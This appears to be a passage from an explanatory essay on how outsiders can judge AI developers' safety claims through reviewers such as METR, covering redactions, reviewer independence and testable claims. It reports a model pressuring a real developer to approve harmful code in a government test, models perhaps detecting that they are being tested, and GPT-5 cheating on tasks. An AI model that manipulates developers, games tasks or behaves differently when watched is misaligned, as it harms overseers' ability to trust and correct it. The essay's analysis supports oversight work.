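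The evidence available to outsiders is less conclusive. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

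METR based its conclusion on more evidence than this, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential and could help other developers speed up. According to Mowshowitz, it included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders therefore know that progress has roughly doubled, but can't judge for themselves whether it will double again, which timelines depend on.

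Anthropic's reason for withholding details may be sincere, since a company that fears a race shouldn't publish information that would help competitors speed up. But withholding them also protects its commercial lead. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers who doubt Anthropic therefore have to decide how much to trust METR instead.

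Redactions can also make a company look safer than it is. In October, METR said that examples missing from the public version of the August report had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would have thought the monitoring was stronger, unaware of the contrary evidence. However, Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this criticism or the one about acceleration.

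### How independent the reviewer is

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's control over publication has varied. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. The terms had clearly improved by November, when Anthropic could redact non-public information and METR could tell readers if this had affected its findings.

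*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, and a reviewer may soften a report to keep access even if the company doesn't pay her.

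METR's published conclusions don't appear biased in Anthropic's favor, since METR has repeatedly called the company's evidence inadequate. But friendship could influence evaluators in less obvious ways, such as by making them more willing to trust what they hear in an interview. The evaluators may also be biased in the other direction, because a group that exists to study AI risk has an incentive to find it.

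A government reviewer has different incentives from an AI company. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model pressured a real developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Improved training is the more favorable explanation for a company that sells the models. A second reviewer is most valuable in a case like this, where both sides accept the facts but disagree about how to explain them.

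### Reviews of other developers

Anthropic has had more published scrutiny of this kind than its rivals, so a longer list of criticisms doesn't mean it is less honest. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, but thought it unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about its methods, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

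The closest thing to a comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Apart from exceptions METR noted, none withheld information important to the report's conclusions. METR also lists Amazon as a partner in its pilot risk assessments, but not Musk's xAI, so outsiders have no equivalent METR record to compare for xAI.

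Companies choose whether to take part in reviews, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. The people who dismiss the danger most firmly are also the hardest to review, because neither Huang's 0% risk estimate nor Marc Andreessen's remark about toasters comes with a safety report to check. METR's work therefore provides the most evidence about Anthropic, whose chief executive already has a high risk estimate, and the least about the people who best fit the critics' theory.

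### What outsiders can ask for

An outsider who can't check someone's p(doom) can ask that person for a related claim that might prove false within months. A company might say, for example, that its monitoring system catches 95% of attempts at sabotage. A reviewer could test this by planting 100 such attempts. If the claim is true, the system has only about a 1% chance of missing more than ten, so eleven misses would be strong evidence against the claim. Passing would show that the claim had held up in a test it could have failed, though not that the company could control a superintelligence.

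Before the test begins, the company should also say what result would change its mind. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration was useful because it gave METR something definite to dispute, whereas almost any speedup could have counted as "significantly faster".

Some evidence has to stay secret, but more than one reviewer can examine it. If METR and a government institute separately reached the same conclusion from the same redacted material, readers would depend less on trusting either one. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full report even if the public couldn't.

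Finally, the reviewer's income and access shouldn't depend on what the review finds. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party and government power to block dangerous models. Under one version of his plan, private organisations would do the testing under government supervision. If developers could choose and pay their own testers, the testers would have the same reason to please developers that stock analysts had to please the companies they covered. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the testers and paying them from a fee that every developer owes, whatever the tests find.
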